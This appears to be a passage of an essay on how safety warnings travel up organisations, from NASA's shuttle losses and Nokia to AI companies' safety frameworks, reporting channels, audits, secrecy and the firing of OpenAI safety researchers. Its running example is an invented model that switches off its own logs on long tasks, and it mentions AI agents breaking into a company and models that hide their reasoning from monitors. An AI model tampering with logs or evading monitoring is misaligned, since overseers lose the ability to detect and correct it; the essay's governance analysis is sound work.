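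Little of this doubt was visible by the time managers saw the analysis. According to a later NASA account, the engineers mentioned high uncertainty but still concluded that there was "no safety of flight issue". A busy manager could easily remember only the conclusion. The crucial fact, that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests, was near the bottom of a slide with a heading about how conservative the test data were. The presentation did not cover the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's front edge, which the foam might have hit, and no manager asked about them.

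The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, as engineers had on the night before the Challenger launch. They needed photographs to prove it, but managers would not seek photographs until the engineers had proof. NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but did not challenge the analysis, and the most senior of them deferred to the programme's managers. The Board added in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

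The Board blamed NASA's organisational system for the loss of both Challenger and Columbia. This agrees with Vaughan's theory but doesn't test it independently, because she had testified to the inquiry. Still, NASA had had the Challenger findings for 17 years when its engineers again ended up having to prove that there was danger. A task group checked whether NASA had met the Board's 15 conditions for flying again. Before the next shuttle flight, some of the group's members wrote, in observations that SpaceRef republished, that NASA's leaders had concentrated on those conditions and missed chances to deal with how the organisation behaved.

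### Two kinds of fear at Nokia

In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share had fallen to about a third, and it later sold its phone business to Microsoft. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) uses 76 interviews with Nokia's executives, middle managers and engineers, and with outside experts, to examine why the company could not match Apple's iPhone.

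Nokia's leaders knew about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive told his staff to deal with the company's lack of touch screens. But the leaders misjudged how quickly Nokia could write the software.

Senior executives feared competitors and shareholders, so they demanded faster results. Middle managers feared their superiors and one another. Several described a former chief executive, by then chairman, who shouted at people in front of colleagues. They also saw executives favour managers who promised more and take work away from those who said a deadline was impossible. One manager recalled a supervisor telling him to move the points on a chart so progress looked better. In another unit, people who expected to be late waited for a different team to admit its delay first.

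These reports affected what executives chose to build. One executive said that phones came out a year or two late, but in meetings they were always said to be a month or two from completion. Executives never started improvements that would have taken six months, because they thought the work would delay a phone that was nearly finished.

Nokia's executives also hid the fact that Symbian, the company's main operating system, was inferior to Apple's. One told Vuori and Huy that he couldn't admit this in public because sales would suffer, and he wanted staff to keep their faith in the product. Executives played down the iPhone in public. Many middle managers concluded that they had little to fear from Apple, so they saw no reason to risk their careers over a software delay. This comes close to a closed information loop, though the leaders withheld information because they feared for sales and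 morale, not because they distrusted their staff.

Fear probably did less damage where leaders understood the technology. Vuori and Huy point out that Apple's Steve Jobs also frightened his managers, but he worked closely on the iPhone, so they could hardly mislead him about it. Nokia's executives admitted that none of them was a software expert, and one middle manager said this made it possible to give them embellished reports.

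The interviews took place two to four years after Nokia's failure, when everyone involved had a reason to blame someone else. Vuori and Huy tried to reduce this problem by asking people at different levels about the same events and checking confidential documents from the time. They showed their explanation to 23 interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers and invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the explanation. The study doesn't compare Nokia with a similar company, so it can't show how Nokia would have done without the fear. Nokia might have failed anyway because its operating system was badly designed.

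### Organisations where juniors can stop the work

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that did dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents, such as air traffic control, nuclear power stations and American aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations.

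On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor could halt flight operations without asking permission, and had a duty to do so on seeing a danger. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong. The researchers also found that during the busiest periods, the person who knew most about the immediate problem made the decision, whatever his rank. The normal chain of command returned when the pressure eased.

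A sailor on an aircraft carrier who suspects that something is wrong can halt the aircraft, and whoever wants to resume has to show that the deck is clear. Boisjoly could object to the Challenger launch, but Thiokol's managers and then NASA's had to agree before it would be stopped.

Vuori and Huy suggest that people might report more honestly on ships and flight decks than in companies because bad information on a flight deck causes visible harm almost at once, while a false report in a business may go unnoticed for months. A false report about log tampering by an AI model could go unnoticed until long after release.

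The Berkeley researchers chose organisations known for safety, so their work has the opposite bias to an accident inquiry. The right to halt operations may prevent accidents, or it may just be common in organisations that also train constantly and can easily afford spare equipment. To tell which explanation is correct, researchers would need to look for the same right in organisations with poor safety records.

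### From shuttles and phones to AI models

Accident inquiries can't show how often the people who gave warnings were wrong. Suppose engineers object to 50 launches, managers overrule them every time, and two of the launches end in disaster. Investigators will find that managers ignored a warning before each disaster, but they would find the same if the engineers had objected only to those two launches. A company deciding how much weight to give its safety staff's warnings needs to know how often they are wrong, and it can learn that only if it also records the warnings that weren't followed by an accident.

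The 48 safe launches would not prove that the engineers were wrong to object. If each of the 50 launches had a one in 25 chance of failing, every objection might have been justified, and most of the shuttles would still have returned safely. Similarly, if an AI company releases a model over an objection and sees no harm, that does not prove the objection was wrong.

The lessons about schedule pressure at NASA should apply to AI companies with little change. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described intense pressure on the shuttle programme to deliver a part of the International Space Station by a fixed date, and called the deadline artificial. The launch date in the invented AI company is similar, because the company's board chose it to suit a funding round. Like Boisjoly, the researcher has a worrying pattern in a small number of cases and no explanation for it, so a manager who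 demands proof of danger will always be able to launch.

AI companies also differ from Nokia and Thiokol in what people risk by speaking up. Many of Nokia's middle managers lived in Finland, where they could see no better employer, and they had much to lose by annoying their superiors. A sought-after AI researcher can leave more easily, but the freedom to speak doesn't necessarily bring influence. Vuori and Huy interviewed a software leader who had earned millions and confronted executives directly, and they found that his superiors had sidelined him. Thiokol was a supplier that depended on NASA's business. A safety team inside an AI company has no contract to lose, but its managers may still want to please the people who set its budget.

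AI researchers are used to disputing each other's results in the open, but this may not protect their companies from NASA's mistakes. The people on the call before the Challenger launch argued over charts and data for more than two hours, and the senior Marshall engineer testified that nobody had stopped anyone from speaking. But the dispute then stayed among the people who had taken part in it. According to the Online Ethics Center, the Commission learned of the call from Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had opposed the launch.

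## What company documents and laws say about who is told

Marshall's managers could decide for themselves not to take the O-ring dispute any higher. AI companies' published safety frameworks include rules about who must be told of such matters. These policies also set out which risks the company tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

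A framework is good evidence of what a company has promised but weak evidence of what its staff do. Some of these promises now have legal force. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

### From OpenAI's testers to its board

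OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Staff test new models in these areas and report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If a model is capable enough to need special safeguards, the group also judges those safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards or call for stronger ones. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides.

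| Question | OpenAI's rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the risk assessment? | Staff who test the model and its safeguards, in written reports | How much a manager may cut or soften first |
| Who advises? | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive or his designate appoints for a year at a time | Whether a member who disagrees with the chair can put that on record |
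| Who decides? | The chief executive or his designate | Whether he must tell the board when he rejects the advice |
| What does the board receive? | Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports | Which reports it gets without asking |
| How can staff object? | Any employee can report a suspected breach | Whether anyone must answer before the release |

The advisory group can't delay a release by withholding its opinion, because OpenAI's leaders may decide without it. The chief executive, whom the group advises, also decides whether its members are reappointed. The employees Prendergast described shaded their reports towards what their supervisor believed, and a member who hopes for another year has a similar reason to guess what the chief executive wants. OpenAI does promise to keep a record of the reports the group receives and the group's reasoning, so a director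 who read it could see whether the advice followed from the evidence.

Formally, the board's committee can require information from the chief executive, and the full board can reverse his decision. But a director has to know what to ask for. In the invented company, the board heard "Safety tests complete, nothing that blocks release", which would give directors no reason to request the researcher's note.

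*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a later OpenAI document, adds more checks. It says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before outsiders can use it. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, but OpenAI doesn't commit to showing either body any particular result.

The invented researcher's finding would not fit neatly into this system. A model that switches off its logs is undermining its safeguards. OpenAI lists this danger as a "Research Category", which means that it studies the danger but does not yet track it at each release. The advisory group receives periodic reviews of such dangers. If the model has also reached the level OpenAI calls High in an area such as cyberattacks, the argument that its safeguards are good enough must hold up despite the tampering. Whether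 the group sees the 15% figure before 12 May could therefore depend on a different test that another team ran.

OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The researcher could use this right to check for filtering, because she would notice if the summary gave 3% and omitted 15%. But she would have to know that a decision was near, and OpenAI sets no deadline for answering her. The right also doesn't cover launch dates or customers. In April 2025, a former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

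In May 2026, OpenAI wrote another document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under it, the company records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This could preserve a caveat through several hand-offs. The record for the invented model might state that the case for release fails if tampering exceeds 5% on long tasks, and anyone who later saw the 15% figure would know that the case had failed. The newer document also includes smaller harms than the *Preparedness Framework*, which is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

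When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### A second signature at Anthropic, and councils at Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, evaluators wrote a report on a model's dangerous capabilities, and the company invited comments from other teams who knew the work. The chief executive and a safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then made the final decision together. Before a release, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Employees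 could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and a report about the officer's conduct could go to a director.

Requiring a second signature protects a warning only if the signer is free to refuse. From late 2024 the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who also led its scientific work. He could understand a technical warning without a summary, but he was judging models that his own researchers had built. The Trust has indirect influence through its members' power to change who sits on the board, but that is a slow way to respond to a disputed test a week before a launch.

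Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with one built around Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and its protections against them. When Anthropic publishes one, testers can compare it with what they found. OpenAI's employees can do the same with a summary, but they have to request it.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less specific. When a model came close to a dangerous level of capability, "appropriate" corporate bodies were to review and approve the response. The company named three councils as examples but did not specify which would handle a given case, so an employee who disagreed with a decision would first have to find out who had made it.

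### What the December 2025 ratings measured

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares all twelve published frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. With each score, they gave the supporting passages, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

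Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

| What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk governance as a whole | Median 20%; best practice across all companies 75% |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | Median 0%; Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each |
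| A role for internal audit | Seven of the twelve companies at 0% |

The gap between the median and best practice was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. The researchers suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance methods from older industries, while some of the science needed to analyse AI risks doesn't exist yet. If so, most companies could improve their reporting lines without waiting for new science, for example by appointing a risk officer with a duty to inform the board, as banks commonly do.

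Most of the frameworks did not assign anyone in writing to report bad news or to challenge the managers who receive it. The researchers also found that it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto over major steps such as pausing development.

But they scored only what companies wrote, so a company with an excellent internal auditor it never mentioned would get 0% on that criterion, while one that promised an auditor and then ignored him could do well. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring takes judgement. The standard is demanding and partly their own, since it follows a scheme that Campos, one of the researchers, had proposed earlier with others. The ratings predate Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's reorganisation.

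### OpenAI moves its safety teams

OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made one team, Preparedness, responsible for running evaluations, monitoring and forecasting risks, and combining this work in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The team also collected proposed safeguards from other departments.

This arrangement had changed by April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that the advisory group had taken over all governance. But OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness that December, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). In February 2026 it gave the post to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

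In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over his post (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and split its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin (2026) had repeated the newspaper's account in *OpenAI split up the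 team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without first asking OpenAI for comment, and she later added the denial. She also pointed out that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether specialists who answer to the same head of safety still make up a Preparedness team. The spokesperson's statement, which also appears in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), mentions Jain but no head of preparedness. In May, the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness could each propose changes to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so if OpenAI has merged the two posts, one fewer person can propose a stricter rule.

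Constantin's main worry is that no single team now has a complete view. The log tampering illustrates why this might matter. It weakens the safeguards for cyberattacks, biology and self-improvement, because all of them rely on monitoring, but it isn't a result about any one of those areas. Three specialists could therefore each assume that one of the others had reported it. A separate team responsible for the whole assessment couldn't assume that reporting it was someone else's job.

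The other argument for a separate safety team is independence. The team's leader can tell the chief executive that a model isn't ready without first persuading the head of research, whose researchers built it. A head of research who oversees the safety teams can soften or stop that message before the chief executive hears it.

The argument for merging safety staff into the teams that train models is that it gives them access to the work. Safety staff who sit with the people training a model may learn about a problem months before a formal test would reveal it, and may also learn the schedule. The safety experts who questioned OpenAI's separate superalignment team in 2024 told The Information that such a split could create an "us-versus-them dynamic", which resembles the low-trust cycle that Fox described.

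A leader with authority over both kinds of work can also act on a warning without having to persuade another department. In August 2026, after OpenAI tightened its rules, Glaese said that researchers would be unable to proceed with affected work until training runs met the new requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She was speaking at a time of intense outside scrutiny. When scrutiny is lower, she would have to choose between a research deadline and a doubtful test result, both her responsibility, and nobody above her might learn about the choice.

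A safety team separate from research may hear about a problem too late, while a team merged into research may hear early but have trouble getting the warning out of the department. OpenAI's advisory group could partly make up for this if it receives the testers' reports directly, but it would help less if the head of research decided what it received.

### How a concern travels through OpenAI's own channel

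When the ordinary route fails, staff need a bypass channel, by which they can reach the top or an outside body without going through their managers. Suppose the researcher learns in April that the board has heard nothing about the 15% figure. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), her complaint would travel as follows:

1. She raises it in ordinary meetings. OpenAI prefers this, because people need a lot of context to judge a safety question.
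2. If that doesn't work, or she feels uncomfortable trying it, she goes to the Compliance team or uses the Integrity Line, through which she can stay anonymous.
3. Compliance asks subject specialists to help establish whether the right decision-makers are deciding "based on sufficient information".
4. Compliance either concludes that they are or passes the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee.
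5. Compliance tells her when the review has ended.

The third step is a direct check for filtering, but its value depends on what Compliance looks at. If the specialists read only the head of safety's summary, they may decide that the chief executive has enough information. They would have to compare the summary with the researcher's original note to see what was missing.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. For a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. The part of the policy on safety concerns contains no such deadlines, and OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation. The two categories can overlap, because an intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct, while "noncompliance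 with the Preparedness Framework" is listed as an example of a safety concern. The researcher may not know whether her manager dropped the figure on purpose, so she can't be sure which procedure will apply to her report.

AIWI, a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and called it the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI had addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part. But an employee who disagrees with the outcome of a report has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the board's committee. The policy also does not explain how independent Compliance is from executives. As of January 2026, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its own framework, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable.

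AIWI advises employees to see a lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal reporters made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people may report internally. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people reported internally and 90 of them suffered retaliation, while 10 of the 50 who reported externally did. Internal reporters would make up 90% of the cases, but their risk would be about 9.5%, compared with 20% for external reporters. A US Supreme Court ruling is a better argument for AIWI's advice. Under that ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on finance, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only within their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

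### What California requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to run an anonymous reporting channel if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

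The researcher would qualify, but the salesperson who knows that the first customer runs an electricity grid probably would not, even though the tampering is dangerous because of that customer. A company can open the channel to more people, and AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not restrict which employees can use its anonymous line.

A covered employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Catastrophic here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is a high bar for someone with 40 tests and no explanation, because she believes only that something may be wrong.

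If her report qualifies, the company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it takes. At least once a quarter, it must also share such reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. The quarterly duty is unusual because the board receives these reports without having to ask. A head of safety who thinks the matter is under control can't lawfully keep the directors from hearing of it.

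The timing is much less helpful. If the directors received their last batch of reports on 15 March and the researcher files one at the end of the month, her report may not reach them until the next batch is due on 15 June, nearly five weeks after the launch. The law also doesn't require the company to delay the release while it investigates. Quarterly reports can show directors that a complaint is recurring, but a warning about a particular launch may need a faster route.

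She could instead go to the California attorney general or a federal authority. The company may not punish her for doing so if she has reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or a breach of the Act.

Employees also have to know that the channel exists. A company can meet its duty to inform them by displaying a notice of their rights at all times or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention an annual notice, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, and gave no separate procedure for complaints against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things even if the policy doesn't mention them. But an employee who reads only the policy would not learn that her report could reach the directors within three months, and knowing this might persuade her to file it.

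### What Europe adds

European law protects a much wider group. OpenAI's policy for EU countries extends protection to former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders where the law requires it. A person who reports a concern can ask to meet Compliance, and OpenAI will disclose her identity only to authorised staff unless she explicitly consents or the law requires wider disclosure. The salesperson might be better protected in Dublin than in San Francisco, although European protection depends on whether his concern relates to a breach of EU law.

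The European Union also has a code of practice for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. A company can sign it to help show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and must then give its framework to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Signatories agree to divide responsibility for risk among those who own it, those who monitor it, those who oversee it and those who independently check that the system works. OpenAI has assigned oversight for EU purposes to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. They are formally responsible, but the chief executive or his designate in the United States still makes launch decisions, and the published document doesn't specify what he must send the directors.

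The code comes closer than SB 53 to addressing whether employees trust the channels. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the company's framework. Such surveys would test the beliefs that Detert and Edmondson studied, which can keep an employee silent even when the written policy is generous. Another sign is that people use the internal channels and the company acts on their reports. AIWI found no performance indicators for the reporting channel in OpenAI's policy, so employees can't tell from the policy how many people have used the Integrity Line or what came of their reports.

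### An auditor who works for the board

All of these channels rely on someone noticing a problem and deciding to report it. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argues that AI companies should have internal auditors who look for problems, as is common in large companies in other industries. Internal auditors are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually to its audit committee.

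He describes their place in terms of three lines. In the first, the people who build and release a product manage its risks from day to day. In the second, risk specialists support and challenge them. In the third, internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs and tell the board what they find. Most safety staff at an AI company belong to the first two lines, so when the board asks them whether the tests are adequate, it is asking them to assess their own work.

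An auditor in the invented company might pick two of the year's test notes at random, as Tullock suggested a chief executive could, and trace each one up the reporting chain. She would see all four versions of the finding, which nobody in the chain does. She could report the missing 15% directly to the directors without having to show that anyone acted in bad faith. Schuett adds that internal audit could give the board a more accurate view of the company's risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

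He also acknowledges that audits slow people down and that senior managers can capture the auditors, for instance by influencing their budget or careers. A third limit he gives is that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. This is especially hard in AI, because an accountant can check that a form has the right signatures but may not see that 40 long tasks reveal more than 400 short ones. People who could see it are scarce, and many already work for the safety teams they would have to audit.

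Auditors also work mostly from what a company has written down. They can find a figure that someone removed from a summary, but not a result that nobody produced, as in Pei's model. To learn about the missing result, an auditor would have to ask which tests the staff had wanted to run and why they hadn't run them.

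## Rules that limit what staff may know and say

The auditor in the invented company can trace a finding up the reporting chain only if she knows that the project exists. AI companies restrict which employees may know about a project and what employees may tell outsiders.

### How a company closes off a project

Suppose 50 people at the invented company are working on its next model under a code name. The project's leader approves each person who joins, the security team gives them access to the files, and they may not discuss the work with anyone outside the project. The researcher who found the log tampering is not one of them. To join, she has to explain why she needs to know about the project, which she can't do until she knows what it is.

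A safety researcher might be building a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning steps while her company develops a new model that reasons internally instead. If she hears about the project in January, she can argue against the design or build a different monitor, but if she doesn't hear until September, after training has finished, she can only report that her monitor doesn't work on the new model.

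OpenAI's model designs are among its most closely guarded secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. The secrecy did not prevent some safety staff from learning about possible new designs in 2026 or from having a say. They objected that people would find the models harder to understand or control. One of them, Mikita Balesni, posted an outside proposal against such designs in a message channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Balesni says he later discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member and a senior executive.

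A company can hide a launch date from the person testing the model and still let other staff keep access they no longer need. Jasmine Wang, another OpenAI safety researcher, said she had once needed access to an executive's email and still had it nearly a year after asking the company to remove it.

### The case for secrecy

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without paying to train it. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that OpenAI has an insider risk team to stop employees from passing the weights to outsiders. Ideas can be valuable too. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

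Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argued in 2017 that a responsible project must be able to keep secrets. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he wrote that he expected the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most things a person can, to spend at least a year not knowing how to use it safely. During that time, anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. He thought leaked ideas would also be dangerous, because they could let someone build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. He therefore wanted the project to withhold information from members who didn't need it, and to have security good enough that a major government could not easily steal the code.

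Press leaks can spread ideas in the same way. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. An employee who leaks a dangerous design as a warning may encourage rivals to copy it.

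Staff can also make money by trading on what they know of a company's plans. OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. An analytics company had flagged 77 bets on OpenAI-related events as suspected insider trades, inferring this from features such as the age of the accounts. A publicly traded company has a further reason to limit who knows a launch date, since the date could move its share price.

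### When secrecy removes oversight

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, accepts that some secrets are legitimate but argues that leaders need much better reasons to keep secrets from the people who are supposed to oversee them. His main example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb while Congress knew almost nothing about it. Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that hiding such a project from the legislature should have to meet an "extremely high bar". He thinks leaders who cite the fear of leaks should be able to point to a specific threat supported by current intelligence.

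Saunders also suggests asking for advice about several hypothetical situations before any of them arises. The chief executive in the invented example could ask safety staff in February what they would require before the company sold a model to a bank, a hospital or an electricity grid operator. The staff could then object to selling to a grid operator without learning that the company had such a customer.

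Leo Szilárd and other Manhattan Project scientists petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him. According to Saunders, the project's director responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. Saunders lists being kept uninformed and being isolated from power among the signs that an employee can no longer uphold their principles, and he thinks the safest response is usually to leave.

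Yudkowsky worried about thieves and Saunders about unaccountable leaders, so a company could partly address both concerns. They disagree more about who should be able to overrule a project. Yudkowsky wanted technical leaders to be ready to erase the system if the board tried to release it to everyone, whereas Saunders warns against giving power to people nobody can hold accountable.

Yudkowsky's argument for secrecy came with other conditions. He wanted everyone in command, including the board, to understand the danger, and he wanted an expert in making AI safe to have technical control or almost unlimited influence. A company therefore can't use his argument to justify keeping safety experts out of a secret project.

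### Exit terms that forbade criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI also restricted criticism that revealed no secrets. It gave departing employees non-disparagement agreements, promising not to say anything negative about the company, to sign. Saunders, who received one when he resigned, writes that the agreements came with a threat to take away shares people had already earned, sometimes worth millions of dollars. He also says OpenAI hid the terms from current employees and refused to negotiate. He warned that OpenAI could have fired a Safety Advisory Group member who disagreed with a release and then pressured that person into agreeing not to discuss it.

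Portfolio.hu's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reported that when the terms became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. The company removed the disputed clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where it also bound the company. It also apologised for not changing the wording sooner.

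A duty of confidentiality still stops former employees from revealing technical secrets, such as a model's design, subject to their legal reporting rights. A non-disparagement clause also stops them from saying, for example, that they think the company's leaders are reckless. The risk of theft cannot justify the clause, because that opinion would not help a thief.

### Dismissals for alleged leaks

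OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024, according to Woo and Palazzolo's source in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the leak was a pretext and OpenAI fired him for taking concerns about its security to the board, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If he is right, OpenAI used a rule against leaks to punish an employee for raising security concerns. Mowshowitz finds the claim credible, but he is a frequent critic of OpenAI and is passing on one side's account. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may look harder for breaches by an employee who has annoyed its leaders.

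The next dispute began with The Information's report on Astra. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak, and its security officers asked Balesni, Wang, Tomek Korbak and others to meetings. The officers had the three researchers unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

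On 1 October, OpenAI said that three safety researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The researchers give different accounts of what the company told them (Huo, Hindustan Times and The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

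| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets and had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

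Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. He says nobody told him which messages were at fault or gave him a reason in writing. In their open letter, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also denied being the source of The Information's story, as did Greenblatt.

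OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but its statement did not describe the breach (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). OpenAI said that it generally keeps employment matters private and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She said the company didn't object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

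According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them. They requested answers by 13 November.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not identified the information it says the three mishandled, and messages that have disappeared can't be used as evidence for or against them. The timing is ambiguous too. All three had recently criticised the pace of AI development or OpenAI itself in public, but the investigation followed a real leak. Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so.

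The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell how close they are to doing the same, so cautious ones may avoid contacts that the rules allow. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, which it could do without disclosing anything about their cases.

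### Sharing plans without sharing designs

A company can often tell safety staff its plans without revealing how its models work. For example, the statement "We launch on 12 May because a funding round closes in June" would not help a rival copy the model. It could still move a share price or reach a newspaper, but the company can reduce that risk by telling only a few people.

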